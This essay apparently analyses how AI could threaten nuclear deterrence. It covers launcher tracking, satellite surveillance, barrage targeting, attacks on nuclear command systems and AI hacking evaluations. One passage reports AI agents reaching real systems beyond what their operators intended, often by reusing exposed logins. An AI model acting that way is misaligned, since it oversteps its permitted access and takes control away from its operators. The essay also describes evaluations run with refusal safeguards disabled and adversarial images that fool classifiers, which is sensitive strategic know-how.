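Suppose that 100 launchers are hiding among 100,000 similar trucks. A classifier flags 99 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the other trucks. It produces 99 true reports and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one report in 11 is correct.

An attacker could not simply fire at every report, since it would need weapons for about 1,100 targets. Better software that wrongly flagged only one truck in 10,000 would cut the false reports to about ten. But the number also depends on the amount of traffic. Fetter and Sankaran cite estimates that the same error rate could produce about 100 false targets for every true one, which implies around a million other vehicles for each launcher. A search confined to the roads near missile bases would produce far fewer false reports than a search of a whole country.

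Training such a classifier is difficult because there are few pictures of launchers to learn from. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, Loss and Johnson (2019) point out that a program trained on many trucks and very few launchers can improve its score by hardly ever reporting a launcher. In the example above, a program that never reported one would be 99.9 percent accurate but would miss every launcher. Engineers can add artificial images of launchers to the training data, but the program may then flag ordinary trucks that resemble the launchers in those images.

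Some of this argument is out of date. Engineers can penalise a program more heavily for a missed launcher than for a false alarm, and a network already trained on millions of other images needs fewer pictures of the real target. Loss and Johnson also illustrate the limits of computing with a salesman who must visit 60 cities and has more possible routes than there are atoms in the known universe. That number is a problem only for a program that tries every route, and recognising a truck doesn't require such a search. AI has advanced enormously since 2019, so a nuclear state should not rely on an argument about what software can't learn.

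Their point about testing has held up better. A disarming strike happens once, against an enemy trying to fool the software, and no simulation can show for certain how the software will perform. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that learned to recognise a single missile seen at an angle. When the testers switched to several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. If the program reported a 90 percent chance of finding each launcher and the true chance was 25 percent, a leader who trusted it would expect a 35 percent chance of finding all of ten launchers, when the true chance was about one in a million.

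A country hiding its missiles can also look for errors to exploit in the attacker's image-recognition software. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it, and the same changes often fool other networks. The country can therefore develop such changes using its own software, without seeing the attacker's. In 2020 researchers defeated 13 recently proposed defences against this technique. Fetter and Sankaran add that neither side has found a method that always works. These experiments probably overstate what a launcher crew could do with paint and panels, because altering a digital image is much easier than altering how a real truck looks to a satellite from every angle.

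### Combining sensors

In *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, a reply to Loss and Johnson, Kallenborn (2019) argues that imperfect software can still be dangerous because it works alongside human analysts, spies, drones and other sensors. Analysts can check a doubtful report against other images or send a drone to look again. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, Bracken (2020) likewise expects the threat to come from frequent, stealthy contact with the target through many channels, rather than from a single breakthrough. These channels include drone video, tracked phones, security cameras and hacked computers, with AI directing the search and combining the results.

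Some parts of such a system have existed for years. Long and Green describe the Real Time Regional Gateway, which American intelligence developed in Iraq to locate a caller within moments by combining intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites. They also describe ground sensors, small enough to be mistaken for rocks, that detect a passing vehicle by its sound, vibration, heat or magnetism and send short bursts of data to a satellite.

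Continuing the example, suppose that a radio-intercept system independently flags 90 percent of the launchers and 1 percent of the other trucks. The attacker can combine it with the image classifier in two ways:

| Rule | Launchers found | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 99 | 1,000 |
| Both systems must agree | 89 | 10 |
| Either system is enough | 99.9 on average | 1,990 |

Requiring both sensors to agree works well for an attacker that wants to limit damage, because it finds 89 launchers and wastes little effort. Missing the other 11 would be disastrous for an attacker that wants to disarm its enemy, and avoiding that means accepting nearly 2,000 false reports. A third sensor would improve both results, as long as the same truck didn't fool all three. A radio silence order or a network of tunnels could defeat several kinds of sensor at once.

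Kallenborn argues that an attacker can wait for a brief moment when it happens to know where every launcher is. A rough calculation supports him. If the attacker knows the position of each of 100 launchers 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it knows all 100 positions at a given moment is about 0.6 percent. If the set of launchers it had lost track of changed every hour, such a moment would come about once a week.

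To use such a window, the attacker would have to know that it had found every launcher, which requires an exact count. The window would also have to stay open until the weapons arrived. Kallenborn himself thinks AI is unlikely to threaten nuclear forces day to day. But the defender can't tell whether the window is open, and in a crisis it may take precautions that its rival mistakes for preparations to attack.

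### Keeping watch from space

Tracking gets much harder as the gap between looks grows. A launcher moving at 50 km an hour for 24 minutes can be anywhere within 20 km of where the satellite last saw it, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres if it can leave the road. If there is one similar truck for every five square kilometres, that area will contain about 250 of them, and a classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent will produce two or three false candidates for the next point on the track. With a ten-minute gap, it would produce fewer than one on average. As with submarines, false tracks multiply when there is more than about one false candidate per look, which happens here when the gap exceeds roughly 15 minutes.

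Shorter gaps require more satellites. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile missiles. Fetter and Sankaran report that it would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area in enough detail to show metre-wide objects only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each.

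Commercial satellites are far cheaper. By 2024 the Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 radar satellites at $5–10 million each, and their best images show objects only 25 centimetres across. But each satellite surveys about a hundredth of the area a large one would. Matching a single large satellite therefore takes about 100 small ones, costing $0.5–1 billion in total, which saves little. Matching all 88 would take 8,800 small satellites and cost $44–88 billion.

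Mass production could lower those costs. SpaceX's Starlink communication satellites weigh about three times as much as ICEYE's but cost about $250,000 each, and the company had more than 5,800 working in orbit by April 2024. If the price of a radar satellite fell to $1 million, 8,800 of them would cost about $9 billion, which a great power could easily afford. Launch is no longer a serious obstacle, since putting an 85 kg satellite into orbit costs about $130,000 at the $1,500 per kilogram that Fetter and Sankaran give for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket.

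A less ambitious system could watch only the missile bases. Lieber and Press estimate that a radar strip 150 km wide, centred on a base, would cover all the roads within two hours' drive. Small satellites suit this job well because a hundred of them can observe the same few places much more often than one large satellite can. Software that follows each launcher from the moment it leaves its shelter only has to avoid losing it, which is easier than finding 100 launchers among 100,000 trucks, as long as the gaps between observations are short.

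### Hitting a launcher before it moves

Ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to reach their targets at long range, and cruise missiles can take hours. An attacker can compensate by covering everywhere the launcher might have gone with nuclear explosions, known as a barrage. Suppose that one warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 km, an area of about 28 square kilometres. The real figure depends on the size of the warhead and how well the launcher withstands blast. At 50 km an hour, the attacker would need at least this many warheads for each launcher:

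| Time from last sighting to explosion | Possible distance travelled | Area if it can leave the road | Warheads off road | Warheads along one road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 km | 220 km² | 8 | 3 |
| 24 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 45 | 7 |
| 49 minutes | 41 km | 5,240 km² | 186 | 14 |

The last row adds a 25-minute missile flight to a 24-minute gap between satellites. The off-road numbers are too high for a 100-ton launcher, which would move much more slowly across country. The table's results still agree reasonably well with Fetter and Sankaran's estimates of several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use several roads or leave them.

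A barrage against China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers would take 924 warheads if each launcher required seven, and 5,940 if each required 45. The first figure is about half of the warheads the United States has deployed, and the second is more than its whole usable stockpile. Launchers that were close together would require fewer. Recognition software reduces these numbers only if it also shortens the time between the sighting and the explosion.

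There are faster methods, but each has difficulties. The US Air Force worked on changing its missiles' targets quickly, and a 1988 analysis found that it could retarget ten missiles in just under 12 minutes, but this helps only before launch. Sending a missile new coordinates in flight would solve most of the problem, but Fetter and Sankaran say the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles for this, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Today's ballistic warheads also can't manoeuvre after their release, about ten minutes into the flight. Hypersonic gliders, which steer through the upper atmosphere, could chase a target that had moved if they received updates. An armed aircraft already overhead would be quickest, but it would have to survive the air defences.

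An attacker's simplest option is to strike before the launchers leave their bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites that can't follow launchers continuously might still detect preparations to disperse them. If both sides believed war was close, detecting those preparations would give the attacker a reason to fire at once, while the launchers were still in known places.

### Decoys, tunnels and attacks on satellites

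The defender can make each link in this chain less reliable. With ten convincing decoys for every launcher, 100 launchers become 1,100 targets. An attacker that struck 200 of them at random would destroy about 18 real launchers. The defender can also disguise the launchers themselves. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile hidden inside what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran argue that it would have been indistinguishable, even in the best satellite images, from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. Software cannot learn to recognise a launcher from images that contain nothing to distinguish it from a lorry. The attacker would have to rely on radio signals, escorts or the route from a known base.

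Radio deception may be cheaper still. The defender could set up hundreds of false transmitters for each real one and use generative AI to produce realistic messages for them to send. Radar jammers and radar-absorbing materials would degrade radar images. Tunnels hide launchers completely, but a launcher usually has to come out to fire, and an attacker that knows where the entrances are can watch or bomb them.

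Russia and China could also attack the satellites. Losing a few from a group of 20 would open long gaps in coverage, but would hardly affect a group of several thousand. Large constellations make tracking more frequent and harder to interrupt, so sabotage from the ground may become more attractive than shooting satellites down.

Many of these tricks work best if nobody has seen them before. A state can keep its best decoys and jammers out of peacetime exercises so that the attacker cannot train its software on them. In the 1991 Gulf War, Scuds accidentally confused the American Patriot missile defence system's tracking by breaking up in flight. Engineers needed eleven software changes to fix the problem, but an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would have no time to revise its software.

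### Which countries are most exposed

Ludvik (2017), reviewing Lieber and Press's work in *Article Review 88*, thinks readers could overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers are. He points to a footnote in which Lieber and Press concede that the results for North Korea don't apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

Their own figures show how much a country's size matters. In a single pass, one satellite can image up to twelve squares, each 150 km on a side. Together these cover 270,000 square kilometres, more than twice the area of North Korea.

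| State | Share of the country in twelve squares | What exposes its launchers | What protects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | All of it, twice over | Small territory, weak air defences | Mountains, underground shelters |
| Pakistan | About a third | Weak air defences | Larger territory |
| China | About 3% | Journeys from bases to protective sites | Size, coastal air defences, weapons against satellites |
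| Russia | Under 2% | Heavy vehicles that need suitable roads | Size, forests, air defences, weapons against satellites |

The percentages are rough because they don't account for the longer duration of a satellite pass over a large country, or for an attacker concentrating on the regions with missile bases. But they suggest that searching China or Russia as thoroughly as the model searches North Korea would take many times more satellites, or very good prior knowledge of where to look.

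Air defence widens the difference. Long and Green think that stealthy American drones could use live video to follow launchers in North Korea and Pakistan. One such drone, the RQ-170, had already entered Pakistani airspace undetected, though another RQ-170 crashed in Iran in 2011. For China, they suggested flying from Afghanistan across northern Pakistan to avoid the dense coastal defences. The United States left Afghanistan in 2021, so that route would now be much harder to use.

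Small nuclear states also face a difficult choice in a crisis. An attacker knows where their launchers are if they stay at base, but if all of them leave, the rival may conclude that war is coming and strike first. Bracken notes that no country has ever dispersed its whole mobile force, and he thought in 2020 that Pakistan and North Korea had been slow to see either danger. Better tracking makes the choice worse, because launchers on the road would no longer be safe enough to justify alarming the rival.

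China has few enough mobile missiles that it has reason to worry long before anyone can find all of them. Bracken suggests that such fears may partly explain the growth of China's arsenal. Russia is less exposed because it has more mobile intercontinental missiles and a larger submarine force.

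## Can AI-assisted hacking reach nuclear command and control?

A hidden launcher is useless if its crew never receives the order to fire. An attacker that could disable a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would not need to find each submarine and missile truck, because one failure could affect them all. AI systems became much better at hacking during 2026, but the published tests involve civilian systems, so their results may not apply directly to NC3.

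### What NC3 does

The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, divide NC3 into four parts: the sensors that watch for an attack, the command posts from which leaders can order a launch, the nuclear forces themselves, and the networks that connect everything. It is a sprawling collection of equipment. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to the retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. American doctrine lists five functions that these systems support:

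| Function | What it covers | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Watching forces, possible targets and world events | An attack arrives without warning, or leaders react to one that isn't happening |
| Decision-making | Assessing reports and consulting advisers | Leaders cannot reach one another, or distrust what they see, and decide late |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to fire or to stop | Surviving crews hear nothing, or doubt that an order is genuine |
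| Force management | Deploying, maintaining and supplying weapons | Warheads and launchers are in different places when the order comes |
| Planning | Preparing and changing plans | Crews fire at targets that no longer matter |

How much a failure matters depends on how a state bases its weapons. A ten-minute delay would use up a quarter to a half of a long-range missile's flight time, leaving little room for launch on warning. The same delay would hardly matter to an SSBN, which can wait for days. Losing communications threatens every kind of force, but only until they are restored. China and Pakistan, which store most of their warheads apart from their missiles, would need working links earlier than other states because they would first have to order the warheads out of storage.

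Early-warning systems have already failed by accident. NORAD, the North American air defence command, has received false reports of missile launches because of faulty computer parts, loose circuits and a training tape loaded into the live system by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a malfunction. A hacker might be able to cause such false alarms deliberately. But Gartzke and Lindsay point out that an attacker would need detailed intelligence, careful planning and a way to avoid discovery. NORAD's staff, after all, noticed the errors and recovered.

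### What protects it, and what weakens the protection

In a separate essay, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, Lindsay writes that the difficulty of getting remote access to NC3 and covertly controlling it "cannot be overstated". Part of the difficulty is isolation, since a hacker cannot directly reach a system with no internet connection. But isolation isn't complete protection. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, disrupted uranium enrichment at Iran's Natanz plant even though its computers were not connected to the internet.

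Having several routes for launch orders makes the orders harder to block, but how much harder depends on what the routes have in common. Suppose there are five routes and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each. The chance of blocking all five is 59 percent if the routes fail independently, but 90 percent if they all depend on one faulty component. Even the owner of the routes may not fully know what they share.

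Old equipment can be hard to attack remotely because it has few connections and runs unusual software. But Gartzke and Lindsay count antiquated infrastructure among the sources of vulnerability. Admiral Cecil Haney, then in charge of American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2015 that the risk of failure was rising as parts of the system aged. Similar worries existed in 1979, when an American task group described warning and communications systems as "fragile", and an audit in 2015 still found known gaps.

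A state can also authorize commanders in advance to launch. British prime ministers leave a sealed letter on each SSBN with instructions for the commander in case the government is destroyed. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. If a state has made such arrangements, an attacker that cut all its command links might trigger the retaliation it wanted to prevent.

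Modernisation could erode some of these protections. Fetter and Sankaran report that the Pentagon has found serious cyber vulnerabilities in the new Columbia-class SSBN and in the Sentinel, its next land-based missile. They think Russian and Chinese weapons could well have similar flaws. In the 1990s the Pentagon discovered an electronic backdoor through which an outsider could have sent launch orders to American SSBNs. New weapons contain software and parts from many contractors, and isolation does little to stop a flaw that arrives with a delivery or an update.

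But new technology can also add redundancy. Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of small satellites to replace the few big ones now used for warning and communications, which would make the system much harder to destroy by physical attack. The change would help less against hackers if hundreds of satellites ran the same software.

### Why hacking alone would not disarm anyone

Even a successful attack on communications gives only a temporary advantage. Canopy Wing, an American Cold War programme known mainly from documents an East German spy obtained, reportedly aimed to block Soviet communications just before an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay think it unlikely that anyone planned to do this without also striking Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviets would eventually recover from the disruption, expect the worst and hurry to restore their ability to launch.

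Hacking is more useful when combined with a strike. The hypothetical satellite system described earlier gave an attacker a 45 percent chance of finding all 100 launchers. Suppose the attacker also has a 50 percent chance of blocking launch orders to any surviving launchers for long enough to find and destroy them. Its chance of escaping retaliation rises to 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 73 percent. If the surviving crews already have authority to fire, hacking doesn't raise the chance above 45 percent.

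Israel is reported to have combined the two in 2007, when it blinded Syrian air defences during a raid on an unfinished nuclear reactor and lost no aircraft. Russia had less success in Ukraine. Just before the invasion of 2022, it disabled modems on Viasat's commercial satellite network, but the Ukrainians still organised a strong defence. None of the more than 100 later cyberattacks on satellite infrastructure in that war was as sophisticated. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that attacks of this kind may work only once, when nobody expects them.

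### A weapon that has to stay secret

A state can parade its missiles through its capital without making them less destructive. It cannot do the same with a method of hacking, and Gartzke and Lindsay build their argument on this difference:

1. Nuclear deterrence works best if rivals can see what would happen in a war. Because defence is nearly hopeless, a state loses little by showing them its weapons.
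2. A cyberattack depends on a weakness that the victim doesn't know about. Once the victim learns of it, engineers can usually fix it. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and patches followed within weeks of its discovery.
3. A state that has found a way into a rival's NC3 therefore cannot prove it without losing the advantage. A vague threat is no substitute, since it sounds the same as a bluff.
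4. The state keeps quiet, and the rival goes on trusting a deterrent that may no longer work.
5. In a crisis, each side then expects the other to back down. The attacker thinks it could win a war, and the victim thinks no sane government would start one.

The third step is an extreme case of the private information that Fearon identified as a cause of war. In the earlier example, a territory is worth 1 a year and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. The hacker's secret intrusion gives it an 80 percent chance of winning, so it wants at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The victim, unaware of the intrusion, believes that it has a 70 percent chance and wants at least 0.56. These demands add up to 1.2, so no division of the territory can satisfy both.

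If the victim knew the truth, it would settle for as little as 0.16, and a deal would be easy to find. But telling the victim would also let it repair the weakness. If the victim's chance of winning then returned to 70 percent, the hacker could expect only 0.24 from a war, so the hacker says nothing.

A full nuclear exchange would destroy far more than a fifth of what the two sides value. Given these beliefs, their demands become compatible once war would destroy a third of it. The danger is that a hacker who expects no retaliation doesn't consider that destruction likely.

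Other writers worry more about the victim discovering the attack, since it may then decide to use its weapons before losing them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but think the discovery might instead persuade the victim that it is weaker than it believed and should compromise. They consider a hidden attack more dangerous. That seems right before a war, but it is less convincing in the first hours of one, when a government that finds its warning screens failing has little time to reconsider its bargaining position.

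The rule that revealing a cyberweapon wastes it also has exceptions. Fetter and Sankaran describe a state that disables one important system to show what it can do and then threatens to disable others. This could work if the crisis lasted only days and the repairs took weeks, and Gartzke and Lindsay allow for such cases. AI may shorten the repairs by helping engineers find and fix the flaw, but nuclear forces will probably install new software more slowly than most organisations.

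The hacker can also be wrong, because an unrelated update might close the weakness without either side noticing. If there were a 10 percent chance of this each month, a way in that worked today would have only a 28 percent chance of still working in a year. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study based on wargames, concludes that the greater danger is overconfidence in cyber tools, which encourages more aggressive attacks on nuclear forces. A secondary danger is that states which feel vulnerable will delegate or automate launch authority.

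### When spying looks like preparation for war

Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, radars, command posts and communication links. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this overlap entanglement. An attack with a limited, conventional purpose can therefore also damage a state's ability to fight a nuclear war, and the victim has to guess whether the attacker intended that.

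Fetter and Sankaran give two examples from a possible war over Taiwan. The United States might attack Chinese regional missiles to protect its bases and ships. Some of those missiles can carry nuclear warheads, so Chinese leaders could see the attack as the start of a disarming strike. China might attack American early-warning satellites to weaken missile defences in the region. Those satellites also warn of attacks on the United States itself, so Washington might think China was about to launch one.

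Hacking makes intent harder to guess because reading a rival's messages may require much the same access as blocking them later. Nuclear states have good reason to spy on each other's NC3 in peacetime, partly to reassure themselves that no attack is coming. If the target finds the intruder during a crisis, it may interpret the intrusion as the first stage of an attack. Fetter and Sankaran warn that even a mistaken belief that such an intrusion has occurred could lead a government to take dangerous precautions.

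AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could add to this problem by entering systems their operators never meant them to enter. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. An agent told to explore a rival's air defence network might enter a nuclear one in the same way. Its operators might not know, and the rival would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

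### How well AI can hack

The best public measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It finished all 32 steps of the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

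AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The earlier network contained a weak route that AISI had planted for models to find, but this one had none. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help:

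| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. OpenAI rates both as "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model can qualify for that rating by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

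Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

- Automated security controls were running, but no security team was watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started as if an intruder already had a foothold.
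- The network was smaller than most company networks. It had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in.
- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.

The missing safeguards matter less here than for ordinary crime, because a government could use its own model or get a developer to adapt one. AISI also calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might get further with more time or better instructions.

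Other tests show the same rapid improvement, but they also show limits. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. The model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. In 3 of 10 attempts, an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview broke into an AISI simulation of an industrial control system, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

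AISI also estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase per year. It measured a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. Newer models have since beaten this trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### From a company network to a nuclear one

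The Zero Energy result is strong evidence that AI can find its own way through a well-built network once inside, but much weaker evidence that it can get into an isolated one, because the setup error gave the models the initial foothold that isolation is meant to prevent. AISI plans to test entry and movement through the network separately in the next version.

The absence of human defenders from tests may be just as important. If an attack takes 1,000 actions and each has a one in a thousand chance of alerting somebody, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 37 percent. A model in a test can fail and try again without consequence, but one noticed failure in a nuclear network could lead the network's owner to block the attacker's access and perhaps raise the alert level of its forces.

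Reliability is another problem. Twelve successes in twelve runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent. That rate is excellent for a criminal who can attack one company after another, but a state trying to disarm a nuclear rival gets a single attempt, against equipment it may never have seen.

Practice could help if the attacker had an accurate copy of the target. Fetter and Sankaran argue that states can hardly test a cyberattack on a rival's systems in peacetime, so cyber weapons seem unlikely to add much to the incentive for a preventive nuclear strike. A state that had already decided to attack might still use untested cyber weapons in the hope of limiting the retaliation. They wrote this in 2024, and cheap AI agents now allow a state to rehearse an attack on a copy thousands of times. But making an accurate copy requires detailed knowledge of secret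 hardware and software. AI could help the attacker steal that knowledge from contractors, whose networks are probably much more like Zero Energy than NC3 is.

A successful run costs a median of $168, so skilled labour is no longer the main constraint. The systems around NC3 therefore look more exposed than its core. Suppliers, maintenance firms and conventional military networks are numerous and hard to isolate, and an attacker can afford to try them all. The owner can use the same models to look for weaknesses first, but it has to repair each one, while the attacker needs only those that give useful access.

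British officials think attackers have the advantage for now. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. That is likely to be especially true of NC3, where few commanders would let an AI agent change a working system. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. By November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. All of them exploited known weaknesses. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI had changed the calculation of risk for all organisations. These warnings are about cybersecurity in general and are not evidence that anyone has used AI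 to get into NC3.

### AI inside the command system

Nuclear states could also create weaknesses by using AI themselves. Shanahan found no evidence in 2025 that any of them intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal decisions about nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decisions but keep it subordinate to human authority. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

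Shanahan thinks these promises leave out most of the problem. AI is almost certain to spread through the intelligence, surveillance and planning systems that feed information to nuclear commanders. A rival might then corrupt the information without touching NC3, for example with faked recordings of political leaders or reports meant to distort the signs of an attack. Errors could pass from one AI system to the next, and leaders under pressure might trust the result without knowing that AI had produced it. He warns that merely believing that a rival has reduced human control over its weapons could be destabilising.

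This risk depends partly on how safe a state already feels. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a government is in its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to take risks with AI. A government that fears losing its submarines and launchers may want software that detects an attack sooner, even if engineers had too little data to train it properly and a rival might be able to hack it. Better submarine-hunting or launcher-tracking AI in one country could therefore make another country's command system easier to deceive, by leading that country to adopt such software.

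## Can a threatened state protect its deterrent without attacking?

A state that fears for its nuclear forces can change how it builds, hides or commands them. In the earlier comparison, adapting was often better than sabotage, provided it was fairly cheap and did not itself make war more likely. Some measures meet those conditions much better than others. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

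| Measure | Cost | Time needed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | High | Years | An arms race |
| Quieter submarines | Very high | A decade or more | Few |
| Better-defended bastions | Moderate | A few years | Clashes with intruding submarines |
| Decoys and other deception | Low | Months to years | The owner can't be sure they work |
| Hardened communications | Moderate | Years | New equipment may bring new flaws |
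| Launch on warning | Moderate, mostly for sensors | Years | War caused by a false alarm |
| Delegated launch authority | Very low | Days | Unauthorised or mistaken launch |
| Automated retaliation | Low | Years | A malfunction that nobody stops in time |

Delegation is cheap and quick, so a government that has prepared nothing else may turn to it in a crisis. Decoys cost only a little more and are far safer, but the government has to build them beforehand.

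### Building more and hiding better

Extra launchers help even if an enemy knows where they are, because the enemy has to use warheads on each one. China has filled only about a third of its 320 new silos, and an attacker that couldn't tell which were full would have to fire at all of them. With two warheads per silo, each with a 90 percent chance of success, it would use 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. On average, one loaded missile would survive. If the attacker knew which silos were full, about 200 warheads would achieve the same result. The empty silos therefore protect the full ones only while China can load missiles unseen, and that gets harder as more satellites watch the sites and software compares the images.

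A quieter class of submarine takes many years to design and build, but a longer-range missile can make an existing submarine safer. China's JL-2 missile can fly a little over 7,200 km, not far enough to reach the continental United States from waters near China. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the Pentagon estimates that China has replaced all its deployed JL-2s with the longer-range JL-3. With the JL-3, even a noisy submarine can threaten more of the United States without leaving defended waters. Stefanick expects new sensors in those waters to help the defender more than the hunter.

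On land, driving faster makes launchers harder to hit. In the earlier example, an attacker needed 14 warheads to cover every point on one road that a launcher could reach in 49 minutes at 50 km an hour. If the launcher drove at 75 km an hour, the attacker would need 21. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment mentioned this option on the 80,000 Hours podcast, adding that faster driving would make accidents more likely.

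Hardening communications provokes rivals less than most of these measures, because fixing flaws in a state's own systems doesn't threaten anyone else. Lalwani said that some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. AI can do little against a bunker that deep, but it might find flaws in the software that connects the bunker to the missiles. Lalwani recommends that governments search their nuclear systems for such flaws now, however fast AI develops.

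### Firing sooner, or without an order

Launch on warning makes an attack on silos pointless if the missiles are launched before the attack arrives. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a reply. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes. A state relying on launch on warning would therefore have to push those submarines farther from its coast, decide faster or keep other forces that can survive the attack.

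Deciding faster leaves less time to recognise a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years, and that leaders launch in response to one in 50 of them. The risk of accidental war is then 0.2 percent a year, or about 6 percent over 30 years. If accidental war is as bad as losing the deterrent to an attack, launch on warning is worthwhile only if it reduces the yearly chance of such an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. In ordinary times that chance may well be below 0.2 percent already. In a severe crisis it could be much larger, so a government might build the system but switch to launch on warning only when war looked close. But a rival that noticed the switch might take it as preparation for an attack.

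In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, expects this pressure to spread. If rivals could track mobile missiles and submarines as easily as they locate silos, those forces would also have to stand on high alert, and leaders would have to use them quickly or risk losing them.

Automation addresses a different fear, that an attack will kill the leaders before they can order a reply. The Soviet Perimeter system apparently left the final decision to an officer in a bunker. A fully automatic system would remove that person, which could make a threat more believable because a computer doesn't hesitate over the consequences. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested this idea in *Out of the Loop* on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. Explicit nuclear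 threats were more credible or more effective than vague ones. Automated threats were sometimes more credible or more effective than threats a person would carry out, but the evidence was inconsistent. The public also thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use, but the members of parliament did not.

The experiment is about threats made to win a conquest, which are hard to believe because carrying them out could be suicidal. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is much easier to believe, so automation adds less to its credibility. Britain's sealed letters to its submarine commanders serve the same purpose without a machine that could malfunction in peacetime.

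### What China's build-up shows

In 2019 China had about 290 warheads, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States. It now has about 620. Since 2020 it has dug the 320 silos, introduced new mobile and submarine-launched missiles and, according to the Pentagon, begun to build a launch-on-warning capability. It is also more than doubling its silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles, to about 50, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk*.

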